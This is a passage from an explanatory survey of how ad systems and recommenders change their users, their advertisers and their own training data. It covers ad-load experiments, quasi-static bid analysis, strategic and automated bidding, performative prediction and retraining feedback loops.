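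*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly mild reaction in an experiment that the company did not control. The researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six it also hid most of the ads from some of them, which cut the ads they saw by 82%. These users spent only 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more content. The researchers kept the extension running for about thirteen more weeks, and the effect stayed about the same rather than growing slowly as it did at Pandora. The comparison with Pandora is limited, however, because many participants had left after nineteen weeks, though at least half of each group remained, and the sample was too small to detect the small monthly changes that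 showed up among 35 million people. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants who used Facebook on their phones still saw ads there.

A second part of the experiment kept the number of ads the same but made them less relevant, by having the extension replace each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. People clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. Irrelevant ads thus appear to have reduced time on Facebook by more than removing most of the ads increased it. The two effects were closer in size on the researchers' combined index of engagement, which changed by 0.03 standard deviations in each case. Neither removing ads nor making them less relevant affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook.

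*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the idea that ads drive people away. It analyses an experiment with 3.3 million American users of a widely used, unnamed search engine. For two months, the company moved the weakest ads from the centre of the page to the side column for one group and left the page unchanged for the other. This resembles raising the mainline reserve at Bing, except that each person stayed in one group throughout. The group with the unchanged page saw 20% more ads in the centre and made 2.47% more searches. The difference in searches persisted after the experiment ended.

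The timing suggests that these users had learned something. They clicked on more ads straight away, but their additional searches came at least a day later. Sahni and Zhang argue that a useful ad raises people's expectations of the search engine, so they return to it. The ads showed newer websites, which the ordinary results tend to rank too low because few other sites link to them yet. The benefit was larger for queries where people had seldom clicked on the ordinary results. The study measured how much people used the search engine, not whether they liked the ads. A fault in the code that assigned people to groups also forced the researchers to leave out frequent users, who would have had the most opportunity to tire of the ads.

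### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same scale. The last column of this table divides the change in use by the change in ads. This is only a rough comparison because the experiments changed advertising by very different amounts.

| Experiment | Change in ads | Change in use | Change in use per 1% more ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora (Goli and colleagues) | one more per hour, about 28% | 2.1% fewer hours | −0.07% |
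| Facebook holdout (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | usual ads instead of almost none | 9.4% less time | −0.09% |
| Facebook extension (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 82% fewer | 6% more time | −0.07% |
| Search engine (Sahni and Zhang) | 20% more in the centre of the page | 2.47% more searches | +0.12% |

The three numbers from Pandora and Facebook are nearly the same, although Pandora's result is usually presented as a warning about ads and Facebook's results as reassurance. The similarity is surprising because a Pandora listener cannot skip an audio ad that interrupts a song, while a Facebook user can scroll past an ad in a second. Format may matter in extreme cases, such as Yahoo's intrusive ads, but it does not explain much of the difference between these services.

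An elasticity of −0.07 is also small for the company. If a service doubled its ads and lost 7% of its use, it would still show 86% more ads in total, so lost use alone would rarely persuade a company to show fewer ads. Google had another reason to show fewer. Its users were becoming less likely to click on each ad, and advertisers pay only for clicks. An experiment that measures only time or visits would not detect this change. People can search more often while clicking on a smaller share of the ads they see, so the Google studies and Sahni and Zhang's results do not contradict each other.

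Ad quality best explains how users changed. It determined whether Google's users became more or less willing to click on ads. On Facebook, less relevant ads reduced the time people spent on the site, even with the same number of ads. Sahni and Zhang found that use of the search engine rose more where clicks on ads rose more, which suggests that people were responding to ads they found useful. Their result applies to the weakest ads that the search engine already considered good enough for the centre of the page. If it lowered its standards further, people would at some point learn to ignore ads, but the experiment does not show where that point is.

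The alternatives people have also matter, though the evidence is thinner. In Sahni and Zhang's experiment, users searched more when the ads were more prominent, and the increase was larger than average among people who had previously used the search engine to look for a competitor. An easy alternative therefore seems to strengthen a reaction without determining its direction. Pandora's listeners could pay for the ad-free version, and some did. The browser extension also recorded time on X and Reddit, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little movement between these sites and Facebook, even when the ads changed a great deal.

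None of these experiments measures how advertisers respond. Sahni and Zhang assume that advertisers did not react, because the experiment included only a small share of the search engine's users. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that tests that assign cookies to groups are unsuited to measuring effects on advertisers. If Pandora or Facebook changed the ads for everyone, advertisers would have reason to change what they buy and pay, and users would then see different ads from those in the experiment.

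## How do a system's decisions change its advertisers?

Advertisers see how many clicks their own ads received, what the clicks cost, and what the visitors bought, but not the search engine's click model or the scores of rival ads. In response to these results, they can change their bids or budgets, or stop advertising.

A florist might earn $1 from an average click and pay 60 cents for it. If a new version of the ad system raises the price to 90 cents, the florist's margin falls from 40 cents to 10, and the florist may bid less or spend the money elsewhere. Because the price of a click depends on the scores of competing ads, a lower bid can also change what other advertisers pay, which gives them a reason to react too.

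An experiment that splits users cannot show this, because the florist has one bid for both groups. With the new version running for 1% of users, the florist's average click would cost 60.3 cents, which gives the florist little reason to respond. A larger test might lead the florist to bid less, but the lower bid would apply to both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out when they are compared.

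Splitting advertisers between versions of bidding software works better if competitors stay together. *LACRM* (2026) tests such software on a large e-commerce platform by grouping advertisers that compete with one another and assigning each group to a single version. Some competition between the groups remains.

### Calculating the reaction

Bottou and colleagues propose using quasi-static analysis, a method from physics, to calculate how advertisers would react. A physicist who compresses a gas slowly enough can treat it as in equilibrium at every moment. Similarly, the analyst assumes that the search engine changes a setting θ so slowly that advertisers have always finished adjusting their bids. The analyst asks how the system would have performed with a slightly different θ if advertisers had adapted to it before data collection began.

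Answering this requires a theory of what advertisers want. Bottou and colleagues assume that each advertiser chooses the bid b that maximises

U = V·Y − Z

where V is the value of a click to that advertiser, Y the expected number of clicks, and Z their total cost. Both Y and Z depend on the bid. At the best bid, a slightly higher one would add as much cost as value:

V · dY/db = dZ/db, so V = (dZ/db) / (dY/db)

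Suppose that a slightly higher bid would increase an advertiser's clicks from 100 to 104 and the cost from $60 to $66. The four extra clicks cost $6, or $1.50 each. If a click were worth more than that, the advertiser would already have raised the bid, and if it were worth less, the advertiser would have lowered it. V is therefore about $1.50, although the average click costs only 60 cents. (The paper prints the fraction for V upside down. Its own equilibrium condition implies the version above, which is also the only one that comes out in dollars per click.)

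To estimate the two derivatives, the search engine has to find out what happens at other bids, and the reliable way is to vary bids at random. It cannot change the bids directly, because an advertiser who bids $2 expects never to pay more. But an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its estimated click probability, so the engine can apply a random multiplier to the click probability instead, with the same effect on the ranking.

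Ann, from the earlier auction example, bids $2 and has a 5% chance of a click, for a score of 10 cents. Suppose her closest rival now scores 10.5 cents. A multiplier of 1.1 raises Ann's score to 11 cents, and her ad wins. A click would cost her $2.10, more than she bid, if the multiplier applied to her bid, but only $1.91 if it applied to her click probability. The search engine charges her $1.91, and the analyst records what would have happened if she had bid $2.20 and paid $2.10.

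The random multipliers also make the derivatives meaningful. Without them, most small changes to a bid have no effect, and then one more cent moves the ad up a place. Averaged over many random draws, clicks and costs change smoothly with the bid. The analyst can then estimate their slopes from the logs:

dY/db ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ · ∂ log P(ωᵢ)/∂b

This is reweighting for a very small change. Each page's weight is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with the bid. The comparison stays close to the system that collected the data, so it avoids the huge ratios that can make ordinary reweighting imprecise.

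### From one bid to the whole auction

Once the analyst knows V for each advertiser, the same theory predicts the new bids. At equilibrium, V·dY/db − dZ/db is zero for every advertiser whose bid is neither zero nor at the maximum. After a small change in θ it has to be zero again, at everyone's new bids. Differentiating this condition gives one linear equation per advertiser, with the changes in the bids as the unknowns. A market with two advertisers might, with invented numbers, give

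−4 db₁ + db₂ = 7 dθ

2 db₁ − 4 db₂ = 0

The 7 means that the change in θ makes high bids less worthwhile for the first advertiser. The 0 means that the change does not directly affect the second advertiser, who still responds to the first one's bid. For dθ = 1, the solution is db₁ = −2 and db₂ = −1, so the first advertiser lowers its bid by 2 cents and the second by 1 cent.

The last step combines the direct effect of the change with the effect of the new bids. For revenue R, it is

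dR = (∂R/∂θ + Σ Ξₐ · ∂R/∂bₐ) dθ

where Ξₐ is the change in advertiser a's bid per unit of θ. The same formula works for clicks or any other average. If the change directly adds $5 of revenue per thousand pages, and every cent off either bid costs $2, the total effect is 5 − 4 − 2, a loss of $1. An experiment on a small share of users would have shown a gain of $5.

The method covers only part of the market. There is no data for estimating V for advertisers who bid too little to appear, and the formula ignores companies that might start bidding after the change. Some advertisers bid very high to win every auction, trusting the second-price rule to keep the price reasonable. A small change to such a bid affects neither clicks nor cost, so the fraction for V becomes zero divided by zero. Capping these bids would at least give a lower bound on V.

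The equations can also become singular, meaning they no longer have a single solution. This can happen when some advertisers cannot find any bid with a satisfactory return, and what they do next depends on factors outside the model. Finally, derivatives describe only small changes, but a search engine would like to evaluate many larger ones, such as a new auction format.

Bottou and colleagues don't believe that advertisers are perfectly informed, but they argue that once a system has been stable for long enough, the most active advertisers will have tried slightly higher and lower bids and kept the ones that worked. Less active advertisers may leave their bids alone for a long time, then change them abruptly when their returns fall. In principle, an analyst could add equations for how users respond and solve all the equations together, but they acknowledge that this "has not yet been fully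 realized". They report no results from applying the analysis to Bing's advertisers.

### How much advertisers know

Some of the best evidence on what advertisers know comes from a market without auctions. *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets* (Mela, Roos and Sousa, 2025) analyses records from a network that sold advertising space on blogs at fixed prices between 2006 and 2009. A typical purchase cost $800, lasted a week and showed the ad 821,000 times. Advertisers found out how well a blog worked only after buying space on it.

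New advertisers started with about six sites at a time and dropped almost half of them within a month. They tended to drop the sites where clicks had been expensive. Half a year after joining, almost a third of their purchases were still on sites they had never used before. Shrinking budgets could explain why advertisers dropped sites, but not why they kept trying new ones, and many advertisers spent more over time.

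Mela and colleagues then inferred advertisers' expected click rates from their purchases. The median advertiser's purchases implied an expected click rate of 0.177% at a new site, about four times the true median of 0.045%. Nobody asked the advertisers what they expected, so the estimate depends on the researchers' model, which was fitted to only 547 purchases by 100 advertisers. It is plausible that advertisers expected too much, however, because they buy space on the sites they are most optimistic about.

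Such errors would distort the quasi-static estimate of V. In an auction where advertisers pay each time their ad appears, an advertiser who expects four times too many clicks will bid as if each click were worth four times its real value, and the formula will use that bid without correcting for the error. Charging only for clicks removes this mistake, but advertisers can be just as wrong about how many clicks lead to a sale. Learning should at least cost them less in an auction, where results arrive one ad view at a time rather than in batches of several hundred thousand.

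Mela and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the network gave advertisers a prediction of each ad's click rate at a new site, based on the results of similar-looking ads. The median advertiser gained 18% in value over six months. Among the 20 largest sites, median revenue rose by 78%, because advertisers who found sites that suited them spent more. The information a platform gives advertisers can therefore change their behaviour even if the prices and auction rules stay the same.

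*Bidders’ Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies how long bidders take to adjust when the rules change. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it takes to beat the next bidder, so bidders can safely bid an ad's full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have to bid less than full value to make a profit. Economists call this shading. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups of websites that sold ad space through the exchange Xandr switched from second-price to first-price auctions. The researchers compared them with websites that had not switched.

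Prices immediately rose by 35% to 75%. After the last three of the four switches, the increase disappeared within 30 to 60 days, faster each time. Goke and colleagues conclude that bidders at first shaded too little and then learned. A two-week experiment would have measured a large revenue gain from the new format that did not last. In three of the four switches, prices initially rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding algorithm, probably because the algorithm was better at shading.

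Bidders do not always adjust fully. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied a platform that made the same switch and found that bids fell, but by less than they should have, given the competition each bidder faced.

### Bidding against a price that learns

An advertiser who understands the system well can cause a different problem. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) observe in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that many auctions on ad exchanges have only one bidder. In these auctions the reserve price is the price the buyer pays, and the seller has to learn how high to set it by seeing which prices the buyer accepts.

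The same buyer may return thousands of times a day. By rejecting prices below what an ad is worth to them, the buyer can teach the algorithm to charge less later. Buyers would have no reason to do this if a new one came along every time, as the isolation assumption implies.

Suppose an ad space is always worth $1 to a buyer. The seller starts at $1 and cuts the price by 1% after every rejection. By rejecting, the buyer gives up any profit from buying today but lowers the price of all later purchases, so the best time to start accepting depends on how patient the buyer is.

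| Loss in value if a purchase comes one round later | Price at which the buyer starts to accept |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 91 cents |
| 1% | about 50 cents |
| none, over 10,000 rounds | about 1 cent |

Ordinary regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm, would not reveal the problem. It compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual choices. If the buyer rejected every price above 1 cent, then 1 cent was the best price, and an algorithm that found it quickly has low regret. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

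They prove that the seller's loss depends on the buyer's effective horizon, the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to each round:

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹

γ is the value to a buyer of a purchase next round relative to one now, and T is the number of rounds. The buyers in the table have horizons, written T_γ, of about 10, 100 and 10,000 rounds. In the worst case, a seller using any pricing algorithm loses an amount at least proportional to T_γ. A seller can learn the right price only if buyers are much less patient than the seller.

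Amin and colleagues think advertisers are usually impatient, since an ad for a film, for example, is worth little long after the release. For impatient buyers, they propose an algorithm that tests prices in some rounds and uses what it has learned to set prices in the rest. Only the buyer's answers in the test rounds affect later prices, and with enough test rounds, lying in those rounds costs the buyer more than it brings in.

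This is a mathematical result about what buyers could gain, and the evidence on what they do is mixed. Ostrovsky and Edelman's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* found strategic bidding in early search auctions run by Overture and Google, and estimated that it may have reduced Overture's revenue in 2002 and 2003. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studied how established advertisers respond when a newcomer makes their clicks more expensive. An advertiser who planned ahead might bid less until the platform had a more accurate estimate of the newcomer's quality. The established advertisers did not do this, and in general bid as if only the present mattered. In the terms of Amin and colleagues, their horizon is about one round, which is too short for them to gain from manipulation.

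Bidding software may give more weight to future gains than people do, and sellers can also exploit it. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies auctions in which the bidders are learning algorithms, and looks for bidding algorithms that the auctioneer cannot manipulate.

### Reserve prices in the field

At least one large field experiment supports the rational-bidder theory. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) describes an experiment that used auction theory to choose new reserve prices for Yahoo's search ads. Revenue rose substantially, as the theory predicted.

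However, a rise in revenue doesn't show how advertisers reacted. In *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment*, Edelman and Schwarz distinguish the direct effect of such a change from its indirect effect through other advertisers' bids. These effects correspond to the two terms in the formula for dR. A higher reserve directly raises the price for an advertiser with no close rival. If it also makes the lower positions more expensive, advertisers have more reason to compete for the higher ones.

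*Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018) describes field experiments on a website's ad space in which advertisers bid more when the experimenters raised the reserve price. Setting reserve prices increased revenue by 32%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a 35% increase compared with having no reserve.

Raising bids when the reserve rises is odd behaviour for an advertiser who maximises V·Y − Z. In a simple second-price auction, the best bid is the full value of the ad, whatever the reserve. Choi and Mela suggest that advertisers want their ads to appear at least a certain number of times, so when a higher reserve excludes them from some auctions, they bid more to make up the number. Quasi-static analysis would then overstate what the ads are worth, because the advertiser accepts a loss on the last few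 ads to reach the target.

Advertisers can also leave, but on a dominant platform few may do so. A US court ruled in August 2024 that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text ads in search, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The increases could not have been profitable if they had driven away too much spending. If advertisers have nowhere else to go, they will react mainly by changing their bids and budgets.

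### When software does the bidding

Most advertisers no longer choose each bid themselves. More than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to Google's *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*. An advertiser sets a budget or a target, such as $4 of sales for every dollar spent, and the platform's software sets the bids. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes the usual model, uniform bidding, in which the software estimates the value of each ad space and multiplies every estimate by the same number to get its bids.

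Automated bidding changes the bidder's goal. The advertiser in the earlier example stopped at 100 clicks because the next ones would have cost $1.50 each, which was all they were worth. Now suppose that software must maximize total value while getting at least $1 of value for each dollar spent. The first 100 clicks cost 60 cents on average, so the software can pay well over $1.50 for more of them, until the average cost per click reaches $1.50. Applying the formula for V to this bidder would give too high a value. Quasi-static analysis could still work, but it would need a different equilibrium condition.

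Automation also makes the response much faster. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) explains that competitors and the supply of ad space change continuously, so any fixed setting soon becomes unsuitable. The software keeps adjusting its bids during a campaign based on the remaining budget and time and on recent results. Bidders took a month or two to react to the switches at Xandr, but software can now begin to react within the day.

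Even a fast reaction can be hard to measure. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024) describes software that scales an advertiser's bids up or down so that the campaign spends exactly its budget. Suppose an advertiser has $100 a day, and engineers test a change that makes clicks cost 20% more at the same bids. They apply it to half of the users. With unchanged bids, the advertiser would spend $60 on that half and $50 on the other, so the software lowers all the bids until the total is back to $100, or about $54.50 and $45.50. In the test, the new version earns 20% more than the old one. But if the engineers apply the change to everyone, the software will lower the bids further, the advertiser will still spend $100, and revenue will not rise.

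Advertisers' slow reactions began after an experiment had ended, but this one happens during the experiment and takes money from the control group. One remedy is to give each half of the users its own $50 budget. Both halves then bring in $50, and the test correctly shows no gain. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) lists these budget-split tests as one of the two most common kinds of test in the industry.

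Budgets also connect advertisers to one another. When one campaign runs out of money and drops out, its rivals face less competition, which changes how long their own budgets last. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) warns that changing one campaign can set off a chain of such effects across the platform. A more accurate click model can have similar side effects. According to *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), better predictions allow finer targeting and alter the competition between advertisers, so engineers should test the whole system as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

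Advertisers' adjustments may never settle when bidding is automated, although quasi-static analysis assumes they do. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) points out that the prevailing bidding algorithms treat the rest of the market as fixed, even though rivals change their policies too. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that even simple bidders with a target for return on spending can behave chaotically. When they do, their bids never settle or repeat, and tiny initial differences grow exponentially until long-term prediction is practically impossible.

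In the first part of the proof, the researchers choose the ad spaces, their values and their reserve prices so that the bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. In the second part, two bidders and two ad spaces are enough to produce chaos if each bidder corrects its bids in large enough steps. A bidder that overcorrects pushes its rival's bids in the other direction, and the rival's response then does the same to the first bidder's bids.

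Both parts show that something can happen, but not how often it does. The first depends on a carefully constructed market, and a platform might avoid the second by making its software adjust more gently. Instability also need not be disastrous for advertisers. Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that closely related bidding methods achieve at least half of the greatest possible value even if the bids never settle. Instability is a more serious problem for quasi-static analysis, because the derivatives describe a shift from one equilibrium to another. An analyst would have to check that the bids had stopped moving before relying on those derivatives.

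## How do a system's decisions change the data it learns from?

A search engine collects data on whether people click an ad only when it shows the ad. If its model overestimates an ad's click rate, the search engine shows the ad often, fewer people click than predicted, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. If the model underestimates the click rate, the search engine stops showing the ad, so it collects no new data and the estimate stays too low.

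Suppose an old ad has a well-established click rate of 5%, and a new ad would get clicks on 6% of pages. The search engine doesn't know the new ad's rate, so it tries the ad on 100 pages. The new ad has a 28% chance of getting four clicks or fewer. If that happens, a search engine that always shows the ad with the higher recorded click rate will go back to the old ad for good. It can then collect millions more records, but they will all be about the old ad, so they can't correct its estimate for the new one.

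This training loop occurs even if the same people with the same tastes visit the search engine before and after the mistake, because the mistake changes only the data about them. The usual remedy is exploration, such as showing the apparently worse ad on a small random share of pages. This loses clicks whenever the low estimate was right.

### A week of sleep reminders

A platform can also explore without intending to. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that this happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform wanted people to use the app less late at night, so 28 celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was time to sleep.

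The app plays an endless feed of videos, and the average user sees about 400 a day. It ranks them by a personal score based on the user's past behaviour, the video, and circumstances such as the time of day. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each of these users received at most one boosted video, because the bonus ended once a reminder appeared in their feed.

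Luo and colleagues sampled 200,000 users, half of them from the treated group. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of treated users and 2.3% of the control group. The reminders increased the app use they were supposed to reduce. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall.

Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

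These averages include the many treated users who never saw a reminder. If the reminders caused the whole difference, they raised late-night use by about 93% among the additional people they reached, which is a surprisingly large effect for one short video. Two checks suggest the experiment worked as planned. Treated users who never opened the app at night behaved like the control group, and the campaign had no measurable effect on live broadcasts, which the video feed's ranking doesn't control.

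### Did the algorithm learn, or did the users?

Luo and colleagues propose that the campaign corrected an underestimate. In their model, the platform combines its old estimate of a user's taste with new evidence. Changing the recommendations carries a penalty, so the platform changes them only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold. The researchers call the range within this threshold the inaction zone.

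Suppose someone would most enjoy a feed with 30% celebrity videos, but the platform estimates 10% and shows that share. Ordinary viewing gives little information about how the person would respond to more. If the platform gives this evidence a weight of 0.1, its estimate rises from 10% to 12%. If it changes the feed only when the estimate moves by at least five percentage points, the feed stays the same. A campaign that temporarily adds celebrity videos produces more informative data, because the platform can observe how the person responds to them. If these data get a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 20%, and the feed keeps the extra celebrity videos after the campaign ends.

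The effect lasted, which is evidence against simple novelty, since a novelty effect should have faded soon after the reminders disappeared. It is also evidence that the celebrities' videos did more than persuade people to stay a little longer that week. The recommendations also tended to shift toward categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment, and the new mix lasted for the eight weeks after the campaign.

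Advertising can also have lasting effects, so Luo and colleagues considered whether the reminders had worked as ads for celebrity content. If so, people should have become especially willing to watch recommended videos in related categories. People watched a larger proportion of the recommended videos in most categories, but the increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. The researchers take this as a sign that the algorithm had become better at matching videos to people, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general increase in people's attachment to the platform.

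Other results fit the proposed mechanism less well. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 0.58% relative to baseline, from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%, while games rose 3.89% and astrology 3.03%. An algorithm that had just corrected its estimate of people's interest in celebrities should have added celebrity content first. The researchers also predicted the largest changes among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

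A change in habits could explain much of the same evidence. If some people got used to staying up during the campaign, the app would have kept recommending what suits viewers at 2 a.m., because the time of day affects the scores. That could mean more games even if the platform never corrected its estimates of people's tastes. The effect on late-night use also lasted longer than the effect on total use, as we would expect if people had formed a late-night habit.

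On a personalised feed, past exposure can affect the present through the user's habits or through the data the platform holds about that user. Google's method of giving two groups the same version after a test cannot distinguish between these causes. A better test would exclude the campaign's data from training for a random half of the treated users. If their late-night use stayed just as high as that of the other half, the algorithm's learning could not be the reason. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that a tiny change to a feed can have effects for two months, but much weaker evidence that retraining caused them.

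### When a prediction changes what it predicts

So far, the system has had a fixed fact to discover, such as an ad's true click rate, but sometimes a prediction changes the fact it is about. A navigation app that predicts the fastest route can send so many drivers along it that another route becomes faster. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is called a performative utterance because saying it performs the apology.

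D(θ) is the distribution of the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every θ. If it isn't, a model trained on data from before its release may no longer fit afterward, and engineers usually respond by retraining it. Perdomo and colleagues treat repeated retraining as a process that may reach an equilibrium.

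Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes a week people will spend on cooking videos, and shows more of these videos when the prediction is higher. To keep things simple, the model makes the same prediction, θ, for everybody. People then watch for an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of the data, so each retraining replaces the old θ with

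θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

The table starts from a prediction of zero and compares this case with one where people respond more strongly (1.2 instead of 0.5).

| Retraining | Average viewing 10 + 0.5θ | Average viewing 10 + 1.2θ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| In the long run | tends to 20 | grows without limit |

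In the first case, each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 20. A prediction of 20 produces an average of 20, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In the second case, each prediction raises viewing by more than the last one did. The formula would eventually stop applying, because viewing can't exceed the number of hours in a week.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the general condition for convergence:

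ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction training pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1, which is true in the first case but not the second.

The theorem does not apply to the ad that the search engine has stopped showing. New data contain nothing about that ad, so the error is the same whatever click rate the system estimates, and γ is zero. Retraining can leave the mistaken estimate in place forever.

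### A stable model need not be the best one

Even when retraining converges, it may not arrive at the most accurate model. Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average error of model θ on the data that arise when model θ′ is in use. The theory then defines two targets:

Stable: θ_S = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

Optimal: θ_O = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. An optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on the data it produces.

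In the cooking example with 0.5, both are 20. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that retraining works in such simple cases, where the model shifts only the average. Retraining can fail when the model also changes how much people differ from one another.

Suppose the extra cooking videos turn some people into enthusiasts and bore others, so that the standard deviation of viewing time is 0.5θ. The average squared error is then

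(10 − 0.5θ)² + (0.5θ)²

The first term comes from predicting the wrong average and the second from the differences between people. Retraining still leads to 20, where the error is 0 + 100 = 100. A prediction of 10 has an error of 25 + 25 = 50. It is five minutes too low on average, but people who see fewer cooking videos are more alike, so they are easier to predict. Retraining would move away from 10, because a prediction of 15 fits the resulting data better. "Optimal" refers only to accuracy, and making people easier to predict is not necessarily good for them.

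The optimal model is also much harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that engineers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces. But to know that a model is optimal, they would have to know what data every other model would produce.

The basic theory also leaves out memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that people in it react to each model as if it were the first they had encountered. Pandora's listeners took about a year to react fully to a change in the number of ads. If a platform retrained its model weekly, its data would come from people who were still reacting to models from months before. Researchers have developed versions with memory, which are closer to a Markov decision process.

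### Changes from inside and outside

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as the season. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is that part's share of the data at time t. The model accounts for every change when αₜ is zero and has no influence when αₜ is one.

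Outside data can stabilise retraining. In the case that diverged, suppose that a quarter of viewing records come from people who find cooking videos through friends and watch for ten minutes on average, whatever the model predicts. The overall average becomes 10 + 0.9θ, and retraining now converges, although the limit is 100 minutes. In general, the condition relaxes to

(1 − α) ε < γ/β

with α as the smallest outside share in any round.

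However, outside data can also change the stable model. In the example with the weaker response of 0.5, suppose that half of the records come from outside. If the outside average rises by one minute a week, the retrained model stays about 0.9 minutes behind the stable one. If the outside average jumps unpredictably, every new model fits data from a week that has already passed. Lee and Zrnic prove a limit on the total extra error from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model. The limit depends on how far the stable model moves over time.

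In a simulation based on credit records, some people changed their finances to get a better score. When the outside data changed at random, retraining did better if the share of such people shrank quickly. When the outside data stayed the same, retraining did better if that share remained large.

Retraining is a reasonable response to slow change, whether the system or something else caused it, provided that people don't react too strongly to the model. But engineers can't tell from retraining how much of the change their own system caused.

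### Three simulated years of restaurant recommendations

One way to isolate the effect of retraining is to run the same system with and without it. This is difficult in a real city, so *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, with 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each metropolitan area. The residents follow daily schedules taken from real GPS records, but an algorithm recommends where they eat, considering only places within a realistic distance that still have room.

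The researchers compared four algorithms over about three simulated years. In one set of runs, each algorithm retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, and in the other, it trained only once. With retraining, 21% to 71% of food venues had gone three months without a visit from simulated residents by the end, compared with 5% to 30% without retraining.

In Boston, for example, an algorithm that recommends places similar people have visited left 61.8% of venues unvisited when it was retrained and 19.3% when it was not. Retraining accounted for 69% of the unvisited venues. Across all the areas and algorithms, that share ranged from 55% to 75%.

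The cause is the same as in the ad example. When a small restaurant happens to get few visitors for a while, the algorithm recommends it less, and even fewer people visit. After four months without a visit, the restaurant drops out of the training data and the algorithm stops recommending it. An algorithm that kept older records might recommend some of these restaurants again.

The comparison between the two sets of runs is more informative than the totals, because the runs are otherwise identical. The totals do not predict how many real restaurants would close. In the main simulation, residents follow the recommendations on every food trip, and fewer venues go unvisited when they follow them less often. A venue without simulated visitors may also have plenty of other customers.

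Weng and colleagues also tried raising the scores of less popular venues. In Boston, this reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54% to 75%, while the algorithms became at most 15% less accurate at predicting past visits. A standard test on old data would measure the lost accuracy but not the benefit, which appears only after people have followed the new recommendations and the algorithm has retrained.

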